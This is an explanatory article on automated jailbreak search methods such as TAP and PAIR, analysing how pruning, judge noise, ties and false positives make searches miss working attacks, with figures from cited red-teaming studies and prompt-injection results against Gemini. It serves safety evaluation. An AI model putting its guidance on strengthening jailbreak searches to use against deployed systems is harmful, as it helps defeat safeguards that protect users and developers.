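# How pruning in automated jailbreak search trades missed attacks against compute

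## How an automated jailbreak search works and where it discards candidates

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do. For language models, this mostly means looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse. Many people still do this by hand, but software now does much of it, using one language model to write attacks, a second to receive them and a third to grade the results. The software can propose far more attacks than there is computing time to test, so it tries some, drops those that look unpromising, which is called "pruning", and develops the rest. Pruning saves a lot of computing time, but it can also discard an early version of an attack that would have worked, so that the search finds nothing and the model looks safer than it is.

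The model under test is the *target*. The *attacker model* proposes candidate attacks, and the *judge*, either another language model or a simpler classifier, scores how close each of the target's responses comes to the prohibited behaviour. An evaluation uses a set of test requests, often 50 or 100, each asking for something the target should refuse. The main result is the *attack success rate*, the share of those requests for which the search reports a successful attack.

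### Why evaluators search

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who reads the target's replies and revises the next attempt can learn where a defence fails, which a fixed prompt doesn't allow. Running a list of attacks that worked on older models against each new one would take much less compute, but the attacks wouldn't change in response to the target's replies.

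The Google DeepMind paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied prompt injection, a relative of jailbreaking in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or other document that the model will read. The researchers had 1,799 test prompts carrying attacks built against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. The researchers then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. The best attack from a tree search worked 53.6% of the time in an email task and 94.6% in a calendar task, whose tool had been absent from the training. These results are not fully comparable with the 18%, which averages over all the test prompts, because each is for the single best attack that a search found, though a real attacker would also use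 the best one.

People can also do the searching. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a red-teaming exercise against an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. They consider both fixed lists and low-budget runs of off-the-shelf searches insufficient for testing a defence. The result of a search depends heavily on how thorough it is, and therefore on which candidates it discards.

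### One round of a tree search

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard example, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). Each *node* of the tree holds one candidate attack, the target's response, the judge's score and the history of attempts that led there. The root holds only the test request. Three numbers set the shape of the tree. The *branching factor* b is how many new candidates the attacker model makes from each surviving node, the *beam width* w is how many nodes survive each round, and the *depth* d is the maximum number of rounds. The term "beam" comes from beam search, which carries a fixed number of its best candidates forward at each step.

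In each round, the attacker model reads the history of every node at the tips of the tree and writes b revised candidates for each. A topic checker, also a language model, deletes candidates that no longer ask for what the test request asked for. Each deletion saves a query because the candidates have not yet been sent to the target. The search then sends each remaining candidate to the target in a single query, and the judge scores each response from 1 to 10. If a response scores 10, the attack counts as a success, and the search stops and returns it. Otherwise, the search keeps the w highest-scoring nodes, breaking ties arbitrarily, and deletes the rest. The next round starts from the nodes it kept.

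TAP discards candidates in two places, using different evidence in each. The topic check uses only the candidate's wording. Mehrotra and colleagues added it because attacker models drift off topic, and a candidate is considerably more likely to be off topic when the attempt before it was. The cut to w nodes uses one response and one score per node. The algorithm never reverses either decision, so deleting a node also eliminates everything the attacker model could have developed from it. A node and all its possible descendants form a *line of attack*.

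Later searches also prune, in different ways. The tree search in *RedTWIZ* (2025) removes branches whose success rate falls below a threshold, but opens a new branch if the same pattern reappears. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses a tree search that attacks over several turns of conversation and prunes branches at every turn, including off-topic ones.

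### What the cuts save

Mehrotra and colleagues set b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. If the topic check deletes nothing and no attack succeeds, the search sends 4 queries in round one. It keeps all 4 nodes, since there is room for 10, and sends 16 queries in round two. It keeps 10 of those 16 nodes and sends 40 queries in each of the remaining eight rounds. In general, the search sends at most b × min(b^(i−1), w) queries in round i.

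| Round | Nodes developed | Queries (at most) | Nodes cut with rounds still to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 to 9, each | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | none, the search ends |
| Whole search | 85 | 340 | 216 |

The total is 340. Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser bound, w × b × d = 400. (The sum they print on the way there has eleven terms, one more than ten rounds need, and comes to 380.)

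Without the cut to w nodes, the tree would quadruple every round, and ten rounds would take 1,398,100 queries for a single test request. That is impractical, so some pruning is necessary. As the last column shows, the search cuts 216 of its 340 nodes while it still has rounds left to develop them. From the third round on, it keeps only 10 of 40 candidates each round, judging each by a single score. A search's *pruning schedule* is the rule that sets when it cuts nodes, how many it cuts, and how much evidence it uses to decide. TAP's schedule is the same for every target and every request.

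These figures are maximums, and real runs come in well below them. Against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, TAP averaged 16.2 queries per request, because it succeeded on 94% of requests and a search stops at its first success. Against Llama-2-Chat-7B, it succeeded on only 4% of requests, so nearly every search should have run its full length, yet the average was only 66.4 queries. The topic check probably deleted most of what the attacker model wrote, since it is the only step that keeps a finished candidate from reaching the target. If so, many rounds had fewer than ten nodes left to rank, or the tree ran out of nodes altogether, and the cut to ten removed few candidates. The topic check may therefore sometimes remove more candidates than the cut to ten does. This is an inference from an average over 50 requests, and malformed output from the attacker model could account for part of the shortfall.

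Off-the-shelf tools can run much smaller searches. PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, ships TAP with a default width of 3, depth of 5 and branching factor of 2, which allows at most 30 queries per request. It also reports how many nodes it pruned. garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, keeps the original width of 10, depth of 10 and branching factor of 4, but marks the live search as inactive by default because running two extra models can require a lot of hardware. Its active TAP test uses a stored list of precomputed attacks, so it has the same problem as other fixed lists.

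### PAIR, which prunes nothing

TAP grew out of a simpler method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) describe in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In PAIR, the attacker model writes a candidate, the target responds and the judge gives a yes or a no. After a no, the attacker model reads the exchange so far and tries again. This single chain is equivalent to TAP with b = 1 and both cuts switched off. Chao and colleagues run 30 chains side by side for three steps each, or at most 90 queries. They chose many short chains because they found that most successes come at the first or second query, and that chains of more than 50 steps do worse because the attacker model gets stuck repeating itself. But they measured this on Vicuna-13B, which PAIR jailbreaks on 88% of requests, so the results may not be a good guide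 to how deep to search a more resistant target.

PAIR doesn't prune, so it cannot lose attacks that way, but it misses them for other reasons. Its thirty chains start from the same request with an empty history, so they tend to begin alike. Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of the first attempts followed nearly identical strategies and that most of the candidates were off topic. PAIR also cannot reach any attack that takes more than three steps to develop. In their tests on GPT-4o, it succeeded on 78% of requests with an average of 40.3 queries, much worse than TAP on both measures. A search that discards candidates can therefore miss fewer attacks than one that keeps them all, although pruning does not explain all of TAP's advantage, because TAP also branches. An ablation they ran on another model suggests that the topic check saves more than half the queries.

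### Three ways to miss an attack

A *missed attack* is one that works on the target but that the search does not report. TAP returns the same empty result whether the target has no weakness or the search overlooked one. The search can miss an attack in three places.

A search may miss an attack because the attacker model never wrote it. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) ran TAP against OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with a fixed width, depth and branching factor, changing only the attacker model. The success rate ranged from 41% to 94%. When they gave one of the attacker models descriptions of known strategies, its success rate rose by 34.7 percentage points. The target was the same throughout, so it was already vulnerable to the additional attacks. The weaker searches may have started toward some of these attacks and then pruned those branches,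 but their attacker models probably never proposed most of them. A wider beam does little to find attacks that the attacker model doesn't propose.

The search can also miss an attack by deleting a branch that would have led to it. This is a *pruning miss*. The topic check can delete an attack that would have worked as written, because the check runs before the target responds. The cut to w nodes seldom does that, since an attack that works should score 10 and end the search. It instead deletes early versions of attacks, such as a node that scored 3 but whose grandchildren would have scored 10. Pruning misses are hard to count because the search never generates those grandchildren. Some deletions also cause no miss, because another surviving node leads to the same attack.

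The remaining possibility is that the attack worked on the target but the judge failed to recognise it. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 100 prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks. The judge they adopted, a safety classifier called Llama Guard, missed 47% of the jailbreaks. They knowingly accepted this, largely because it raised few false alarms (7%) and they thought it better to be conservative about calling a response a jailbreak. That choice helps avoid overstating how good an attack method is, but it can make a target look safer than it is. Miss rates vary widely between judges, and Mehrotra and colleagues reported a rate of 0% for GPT-4, the judge they used. In a search like TAP, an unrecognised success also gets a low score, which counts against the node in the ranking and may lead the search to delete the whole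 branch.

### Branches as bandits

Choosing which nodes to keep using unreliable scores is a version of an old problem in statistics, the *multi-armed bandit*. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it, but the result of each play is partly luck. Each machine is an *arm*, each play is a *pull*, and an arm's *gap* is the difference between its true mean payout and that of the best arm. Part of the theory covers how many pulls it takes to identify the best arm and when the gambler can safely give up on a bad one.

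In the bandit analogy, a branch of the search tree is an arm, and scoring it once is a pull. The branch's true mean is the average score it would get if the judge scored it many times. Suppose one branch would average 6 and another 5. If the judge's scores for the same branch vary by a point or two each time, scoring each branch once will often rank them in the wrong order. TAP pulls each arm once and then eliminates as many as 30 out of 40. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because a gambler wants the machine with the best average payout, whereas a red team wants the branch with the best descendant, and a branch's own score is only indirect evidence of that.

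## How far the judge's scores can be trusted

TAP uses the judge's scores to decide when to stop and which nodes to keep. The scores contain several kinds of error, not all of which affect both decisions. Averaging repeated measurements reduces some of these errors but not others.

### Noise and bias

If a search sends the same candidate to the same target twice, the two scores may differ. Language models generate text partly at random, so the target may write a different response. The judge is usually a language model too, and may score even an identical response differently. Both are sources of *score noise*, random error that shrinks with averaging. Averaging does not remove *score bias*, which is systematic error. For example, a judge that mistakes agreeable-sounding responses for harmful ones will probably repeat the mistake.

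Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured both kinds of noise. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, and had a judge label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. To isolate the judge's noise, Larsen compared the labels it gave to pairs of responses that matched character for character. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to 0.44% of such pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of the noise therefore seems to have come from the targets. But identical responses are probably mostly stock refusals, which are easy to label, and the judge may be noisier on borderline responses.

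*Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks its words. Mehrotra and colleagues set the target's temperature to zero where they could, which should make its responses repeatable. In Larsen's tests, a temperature of zero reduced the noise, but between 5% and 12% of requests still changed label, partly because of the judge.

Judges can be much less consistent on close calls. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models by having them repeatedly compare the same pairs of responses on general tasks unrelated to safety. Both models changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average, and one did so 56% of the time on a single reasoning question.

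It matters which measurement the search repeats. Suppose it obtains m responses to one candidate and has the judge score each of them k times. If the errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average score is

B² + T/m + J/(m × k)

where B is the judge's bias on that candidate, T is the variance due to the target and J is the variance due to the judge. Take B = 1, T = 2 and J = 1, which are invented numbers. One response scored once gives an error of 4. Scoring the same response ten times reduces it only to 3.1, because the target's randomness remains. Ten responses scored once each bring it down to 1.3, but they also cost ten queries to the target. No amount of repetition gets it below 1, which is the bias. TAP uses one response and one score per node, so m and k are both 1.

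Bias in a judge's scores affects whether the search detects a success more than it affects which nodes the search keeps. If a judge scores every response two points too low, the ranking hardly changes and the search keeps roughly the same nodes, but no response ever reaches 10, so the search never records a success. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found large biases of this kind when twelve language models marked student essays. The models agreed about equally well with human markers on which essays were better (correlations of 0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Replacing a model with a newer version shifted its marks by as much as 133 points, so a threshold that suits one version of a judge may not suit the next.

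Each model marked every essay at least three times. Averaging made its marks more stable but no more accurate, or in Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased number". Comparing a model's marks with human marks on a small sample of essays removed the overall harshness or leniency but not the disagreements about individual essays. In a jailbreak search, errors that vary in this way from one response to another are the ones that put nodes in the wrong order.

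Majority votes have the same problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked judges for repeated verdicts on general tasks and measured how strongly the errors correlated. On one benchmark, the correlation for the Qwen3 models was between 0.94 and 0.97. With a correlation of r, the average of k verdicts is only as precise as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent ones. At r = 0.95, five verdicts are about as precise as 1.04 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one verdict and 48.2% with a majority of five. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

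### Ties

A coarse scale causes another kind of error, because nodes that differ in promise can receive the same score. TAP then breaks the tie arbitrarily.

Asking a judge for finer scores reduces ties between responses but still leaves many. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 responses to ordinary prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five, and used them so unevenly that the scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. With about four responses to each prompt, two or more tied for the top score on 40% to 47% of prompts, compared with 77% to 78% when the judges answered only yes or no. In another test on general tasks, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gave identical scores to 67% of the pairs of responses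 to the same prompt.

Ties are probably more common in a search that is failing, since most of its nodes hold refusals. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a pilot of 15 attack conversations in which three judges scored each response from 1 to 5. In the conversations where no attack succeeded, the median score varied at first, then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. If 37 of the 40 nodes in a round of TAP score 1, the search fills seven of its ten places by choosing arbitrarily among those 37.

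Averaging repeated scores can break ties, but only if the scores vary. Suppose the judge gives one node a 2 once in every five scorings and another a 2 once in every three, and otherwise gives both a 1. A single scoring will usually produce a tie, but averages over many scorings will separate the nodes. If the judge gives both a 1 every time, their averages will tie too. Gondara and colleagues ran their judges in a mode that always picks the most likely answer, and note that repeated sampling would make even coarse scales almost continuous.

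Another way to avoid ties is to ask the judge which of two responses is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, this recovered preferences that did not show in the numerical scores. However, it can also introduce a bias toward the response shown first. When Gondara and colleagues asked three judges to compare a response with itself, one called it a tie only 42% of the time and otherwise tended to prefer the first copy.

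Mehrotra and colleagues also ran TAP with a judge that scored only yes or no. The attack success rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 86%, compared with 84% on the ten-point scale, a difference of one request out of 50. The number of queries was about the same (23.4 and 22.5). A yes ends the search, so all the nodes that reach the cut have the same score and the choice of which ten to keep is arbitrary. The similar results suggest that ranking by score was adding little. The evidence is weak, though, because the search can send 20 queries before its first cut. Many of these searches probably succeeded before the ranking mattered, which would not happen against a more resistant target.

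### Checking judges against people

Researchers can detect a judge's bias only by comparing it with something better, usually people. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, using responses to real attacks. They took 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400, and used five attack methods, including PAIR, against four open-weight targets with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. A judge called StrongREJECT first screened the responses, and people then labelled only those it flagged as harmful. Of these 6,642 responses, the researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired outside labellers for the rest. The labels ran from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful.

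The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, or 22% and 78%, but it reports these percentages the wrong way round. A 78% harmful share would also conflict with its report that each higher score had fewer responses, since no more than 60% could then have scored 3 or above. People therefore judged nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's positives to be harmless.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. Many of their accuracy scores were close to that. For requests sent unaltered, the HarmBench project's classifier was right on 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

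A badly chosen threshold can make a good judge look inaccurate, so the researchers also calculated the AUROC. This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it does not depend on any threshold. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack. Responses from the largest target, Qwen 3 32B, tended to be easier to judge.

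Combining judges did not solve the problem. The average of several judges' scores had no clear relationship to the human ratings, and on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong, as one would expect if they share a bias.

Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had screened out as harmless, so the audit cannot provide a false-negative rate, the share of successful attacks that a judge misses. The screening also made the test unusually hard, because it removed most of the plain refusals, which judges handle well and which make up most responses in a search against a resistant target. The near-chance results therefore apply to responses that look like successes, which are less common in a search but determine whether it stops.

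*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) measures how often judges miss harmful responses. It uses 596 responses from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. In the table, *precision* is the share of responses a judge flags as harmful that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful responses that it catches.

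| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 |

Qwen2.5-3B caught 16 of the roughly 270 harmful responses, so it would make almost any target look safe despite its high precision. The three judges with low recall are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a larger model or better wording might do much better. The HarmBench classifier was judging the kind of data it was designed for. It agreed with the human labels on 90% of these responses, far more than in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, where the targets were newer and screening had removed the easy cases.

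Better judging methods exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly judged 5.8% and 3.9% of the unsuccessful responses to be successful. The second set contained no outright refusals, so these results do not depend on easy cases. They may still look somewhat better than they should, because the developers of JADES created the first set and the developers of another of the six methods created the second.

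The language model that applies a scoring method can matter as much as the method. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the second of these sets, which has 330 responses. StrongREJECT's method had a recall of 26%. JailbreakRadar's method had a recall of 99%, but only 29% of its positives were correct. Mu later applied StrongREJECT's method to the same responses with a different language model and reported an F1 score of 85%. F1 combines precision and recall, and a score that high requires a recall of at least about 74%. The change of model is the most likely reason for the improvement. Differences this large are consistent with the conclusion of *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) that a reported attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

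### How a false positive causes a miss

A false positive from the judge can make a search that stops at its first success miss a real attack. TAP returns the wrongly flagged candidate and abandons all its other nodes and remaining rounds. If nobody checks the candidate, the evaluators record a success that never happened, which makes the target look less safe than it is. If a person or a better judge checks and rejects it, the evaluators record a failure, which may make the target look safer than it is, because the search might have found a working attack a few rounds later.

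Mehrotra and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by running TAP against GPT-4 Turbo with four different judges. The judge listed in the table guided the search and determined when it stopped, but GPT-4 always classified the result as a success or failure.

| Judge guiding the search | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4% | 4.4 |
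| Simple check for refusal phrases | 4% | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard | 26% | 78.7 |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge cut the number of requests on which the search succeeded from 42 to 2. The target was the same, so working attacks existed for at least 40 requests on which the weaker search failed. The weaker search averaged 4.4 queries, about the length of the first round. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that the weaker judge wrongly declared success and ended the search. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also running the topic check, so it might instead have deleted too many candidates. But the version that looked for refusal phrases failed in the same way without a topic check.

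The searches with Llama Guard were long and mostly unsuccessful, which would fit Chao and colleagues' earlier finding that it missed 47% of jailbreaks. But this version also lacked a topic check and used yes-or-no scores, so the experiment does not show how much each of the three contributed. The judging method proposed in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* accepts some missed jailbreaks to avoid false positives, as Chao and colleagues did when they chose Llama Guard.

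Mehrotra and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 13% for GPT-4, their usual judge. In a separate experiment on whether attacks found on one target work on others, they had it score each response ten times and counted the response as a success if any score was positive. They thought that doing the same within TAP would bring "only a marginal benefit" and could make it much slower, but they give no measurements.

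They are probably right about that rule. Counting a response as a success if any of ten scorings is positive helps to recover successes that a single scoring would miss, but by their own figures GPT-4 missed none. The rule would also produce more false positives. If each scoring had an independent 13% chance of a false positive, ten of them would flag 75% of unsuccessful responses. Averaging the ten scores, however, could improve the ranking of the nodes the search chooses between.

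### False positives accumulate

A search gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If each scoring of an unsuccessful response has an independent probability f of being a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive in n such scorings is 1 − (1 − f)^n. The table shows this probability with n set to the maximum number of queries in PyRIT's default version of TAP (30), in PAIR (90) and in the original TAP (340).

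| False-positive rate per scoring | 30 scorings | 90 scorings | 340 scorings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 9% | 29% |
| 1% | 26% | 60% | 97% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm during a full TAP search. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.015%, or one in 6,600. When the search stops at the first positive, it is most likely to miss the attacks it would have found late. For example, if the first attack that works would produce the 200th response the judge scores, a 1% false-positive rate leaves the search only a 14% chance of getting that far.

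In practice, false positives are not independent. Nodes that descend from the same parent tend to draw similar responses, so if the judge is wrong about one, it will probably be wrong about others too. This concentrates the false positives in fewer searches, so the chance that any particular search has at least one is lower than the table shows.

The false-positive rate also varies widely with the kind of response. When Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP against Llama-2-Chat-7B, it reported success on 2 of 50 requests, using an average of 66.4 queries per request. Even if both successes were false, the rate would be 2 in about 3,320 scorings, or 0.06%. They report a rate about 200 times as high, 13%, for the same judge, presumably because they measured it on responses that were harder to tell from successes, whereas Llama-2-Chat-7B mostly gave clear refusals. At 0.06%, a full search would have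 about an 18% chance of producing a false positive. False positives are therefore most likely with targets that often give partial or evasive answers, which a judge can mistake for compliance.

Even a very low false positive rate matters when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. At a rate of 0.06% per attempt, it would produce six false positives on average for each request it failed to break. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after they corrected for false positives.

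Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several positives for each request instead of stopping at the first. A false positive then lengthens the search slightly rather than ending it. If each positive has an independent probability p of being a real success, the chance that at least one of N is real is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In their audit, 22% of the positives were real. At that rate, the chance is 71% with five positives and 92% with ten.

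People still have to check the positives. A long enough search will produce positives even against a target with no weakness, and all of them will be false, whatever the formula gives. It is also better to collect positives from different lines of attack, because the judge may make the same mistake on ten descendants of one node.

A search could also send each positive to a second judge and continue if the second judge disagrees. Since positives are rare, this would take little extra compute. If the first judge had a false-positive rate of 1% and the second wrongly confirmed one in ten of its false alarms, the combined rate would be 0.1%, and the chance of a false stop in 340 scorings would fall from 97% to 29%. But two judges may well make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that when all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining one usually was too.

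## How one round of pruning loses a good line of attack

Even if no false positive stops the search, cutting to w nodes can delete the only line that would have led to a working attack. A simple model gives the chance of this.

### The chance of surviving one cut

Suppose a round produces n candidates. One of them, the good candidate, has a true mean score Δ higher than the others, which all share the same true mean. Each observed score is the candidate's true mean plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The search keeps the candidates with the w highest observed scores, so the good candidate survives if its score beats the cutoff, which is the w-th highest score among the other n − 1.

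Take n = 40 and w = 10, as in TAP's later rounds, and let Δ equal σ. On TAP's ten-point scale, this could be a gap of one point and noise of one point. The tenth-highest of 39 normal draws falls close to the level that a quarter of draws exceed, which is 0.67σ above their mean. The good candidate averages 1σ above that mean, so it is 0.33σ above the cutoff on average, with an error of its own. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, its chance of survival is about

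Φ(Δ/σ − 0.67) = Φ(0.33) = 63%

Averaging m independent scorings of each candidate divides the noise by √m. Four scorings halve the noise, which doubles the gap relative to it and raises the chance of keeping the good candidate to Φ(1.33), or 91%.

These figures treat the cutoff as fixed, although it moves up and down with the luck of the other 39 candidates. The exact chance averages over its possible positions c:

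S = ∫ Φ(λ − c) f(c) dc, with λ = √m × Δ/σ

f(c) = (n−1)! / [(w−1)! (n−1−w)!] × Φ(c)^(n−1−w) × [1 − Φ(c)]^(w−1) × φ(c)

Here φ is the standard normal density and f is the density of the w-th highest of n − 1 standard normal draws. Mahamunulu (1966) derived a more general integral that includes this one in *On a Generalized Goal in Fixed-Sample Ranking and Selection Problems*. The exact chances are 62% with one scoring and 90% with four, so the shortcut is only about a percentage point too high.

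| Gap | Survival, one scoring | Survival, average of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5σ | 43% | 62% |
| 1σ | 62% | 90% |
| 2σ | 90% | over 99% |

Choosing ten candidates at random would keep the good one 25% of the time. Ranking by a single noisy score is much better, but with a gap of 1σ it still drops the good candidate more than a third of the time.

The model assumes that all the other candidates are equally good, which Mahamunulu proved is the worst case for a given gap. If some of them are further behind, the good candidate's chance of being kept can only rise. Mahamunulu also showed that, under a particular measure of loss, no rule that treats the candidates impartially does better than keeping those with the highest average scores. In this model, improving the selection therefore requires better scores or information besides the scores, because a cleverer way of ranking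 the same scores would not help.

### Several cuts in a row

A line of attack that needs several more rounds of development has to survive a cut in each of them. If the good node leaves exactly one good child each time and the scoring errors are independent from round to round, the chances of surviving each cut multiply. The line then survives three cuts 24% of the time (0.62³) with one scoring per node and 73% of the time with four. (The fixed-cutoff shortcut gives 25% and 75%.) A full TAP search makes seven cuts, each from 40 nodes to 10, and a line would survive all seven 3% of the time with one scoring and 48% with four.

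Multiplying the three survival chances may give too low a figure if the judge makes similar errors on a node and its descendants. A line that survives one cut because the judge overrates it will probably survive the next, while a line the judge underrates will tend to be pruned early. The chance of surviving all three cuts would then be between 24% and 62%, the chance of surviving a single cut. Re-scoring would not remove these errors if they came from score bias.

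### A wider beam or more scorings

An evaluator with more compute could keep more candidates or score each one more carefully. If the search keeps 20 of the same 40 candidates instead of 10, the good one survives 84% of the time. Scoring each candidate three times and keeping 10 gives about the same survival rate (85%).

But this improvement mostly disappears after the first cut. A beam of 20 nodes with four children each produces 80 candidates, and the search again keeps a quarter of them. The beam has twice as many places, but the good candidate competes with about twice as many others, so its chance of being kept returns to 62%. In later rounds, a wider beam helps mainly by carrying other good lines, if there are any. Keeping half the candidates every round would require fewer children per node, which makes it less likely that a good node has a good child.

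The table compares these options for a line that must survive three cuts, starting with 40 candidates and a gap of 1σ.

| Option | Target queries | Judge calls | Survives three cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 10, one scoring | 120 | 120 | 24% |
| Width 20, one scoring | 200 | 200 | 32% |
| Width 20, then only two children per node | 120 | 120 | 59%, if two children are enough to include a good one |
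| Width 10, stored response scored four times, all noise from the judge | 120 | 480 | 73% |
| The same, but half the variance from the target | 120 | 480 | 36% |
| Width 10, four new responses scored once each | 480 | 480 | 73% |

Re-scoring a stored response takes extra judge calls but no extra queries to the target. In a full search, doubling the width raises the maximum number of both target queries and judge calls from 340 to 644. Scoring every response four times leaves the queries at 340 and raises the judge calls to 1,360. Re-scoring therefore uses less compute than doubling the width if a judge call takes less than about two-fifths of the compute needed to write one more candidate and get the target's response. This is probably often the case, since a judge that returns only a number generates very little text.

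Re-scoring doesn't remove the target's own randomness, which limits the gain. If the target contributes half the variance, four scorings raise a good line's chance of surviving one cut from 62% to 71%, and unlimited scorings would raise it to 76%. If the target contributes three-quarters, four scorings raise it to 66%. In Larsen's measurements, most of the noise seemed to come from the targets. If so, the search would need new responses from them.

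This matters less in a search over conversations, where the target's reply becomes part of the conversation that the next turn continues. An unusually compliant reply, even one that came by chance, is a real advantage for the node, and rescoring the stored reply measures it correctly. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) describes a search of this kind. Each turn, the search produces eight candidate continuations, keeps four and discards the rest along with everything beneath them. When a language model ranks the candidates, the search calls it three times for each one and takes the median.

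If the gap in the model above is 1σ and all the noise comes from the judge, the good candidate would survive a cut from eight to four 82% of the time with one judge call and 91% of the time with the median of three. Averaging the three calls would remove slightly more noise if the noise is normally distributed, but one wildly wrong score affects the median less than the average.

Experiments outside jailbreak search also suggest that better scoring can help more than extra candidates. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model was trained on its own programs after a check had filtered them. Applying a strict check to 8 candidates per problem produced a model that scored 1.78 percentage points higher than applying a looser check to 32, although both checks required one run of unit tests per program. The strict check's advantage grew from 2.09 points when both checks had 8 candidates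 to 3.40 when both had 32. But the two checks applied different standards, so this is better evidence for improving the judge than for running the same judge several times.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared two scorers for partial answers to reasoning questions. Perplexity measures how predictable a model finds its own text, while a process reward model is trained to score individual steps of a solution. When they increased the beam width from 1, where the search selects nothing, to 4, accuracy with the process reward model rose for all three models they tested, by between 3.4 and 8.9 points. With perplexity, accuracy stayed flat for Qwen and fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. They advise improving the scorer before widening the beam. The gains support this advice, but the two falls are weaker evidence because neither is much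 larger than its standard error.

### Choosing the top scores also chooses errors

A candidate can rank first because it is good or because error raised its score, so the highest scores tend to overstate how good their candidates are. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. In an auction, the bidder who overestimates the most tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) recounts classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. It also reports a comparison in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made a profit. The error in the highest estimate is likely to grow with the number of estimates.

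*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect. Leaving aside any error that all the candidates share, the expected overstatement of the best-scoring candidate is

(1 − h²) × s × κ

where s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. For 40 candidates, κ is about 2.16. If half the variance is real, the top candidate appears to be 2.16 standard deviations better than average but is really only 1.08 better. The other half of its lead is error.

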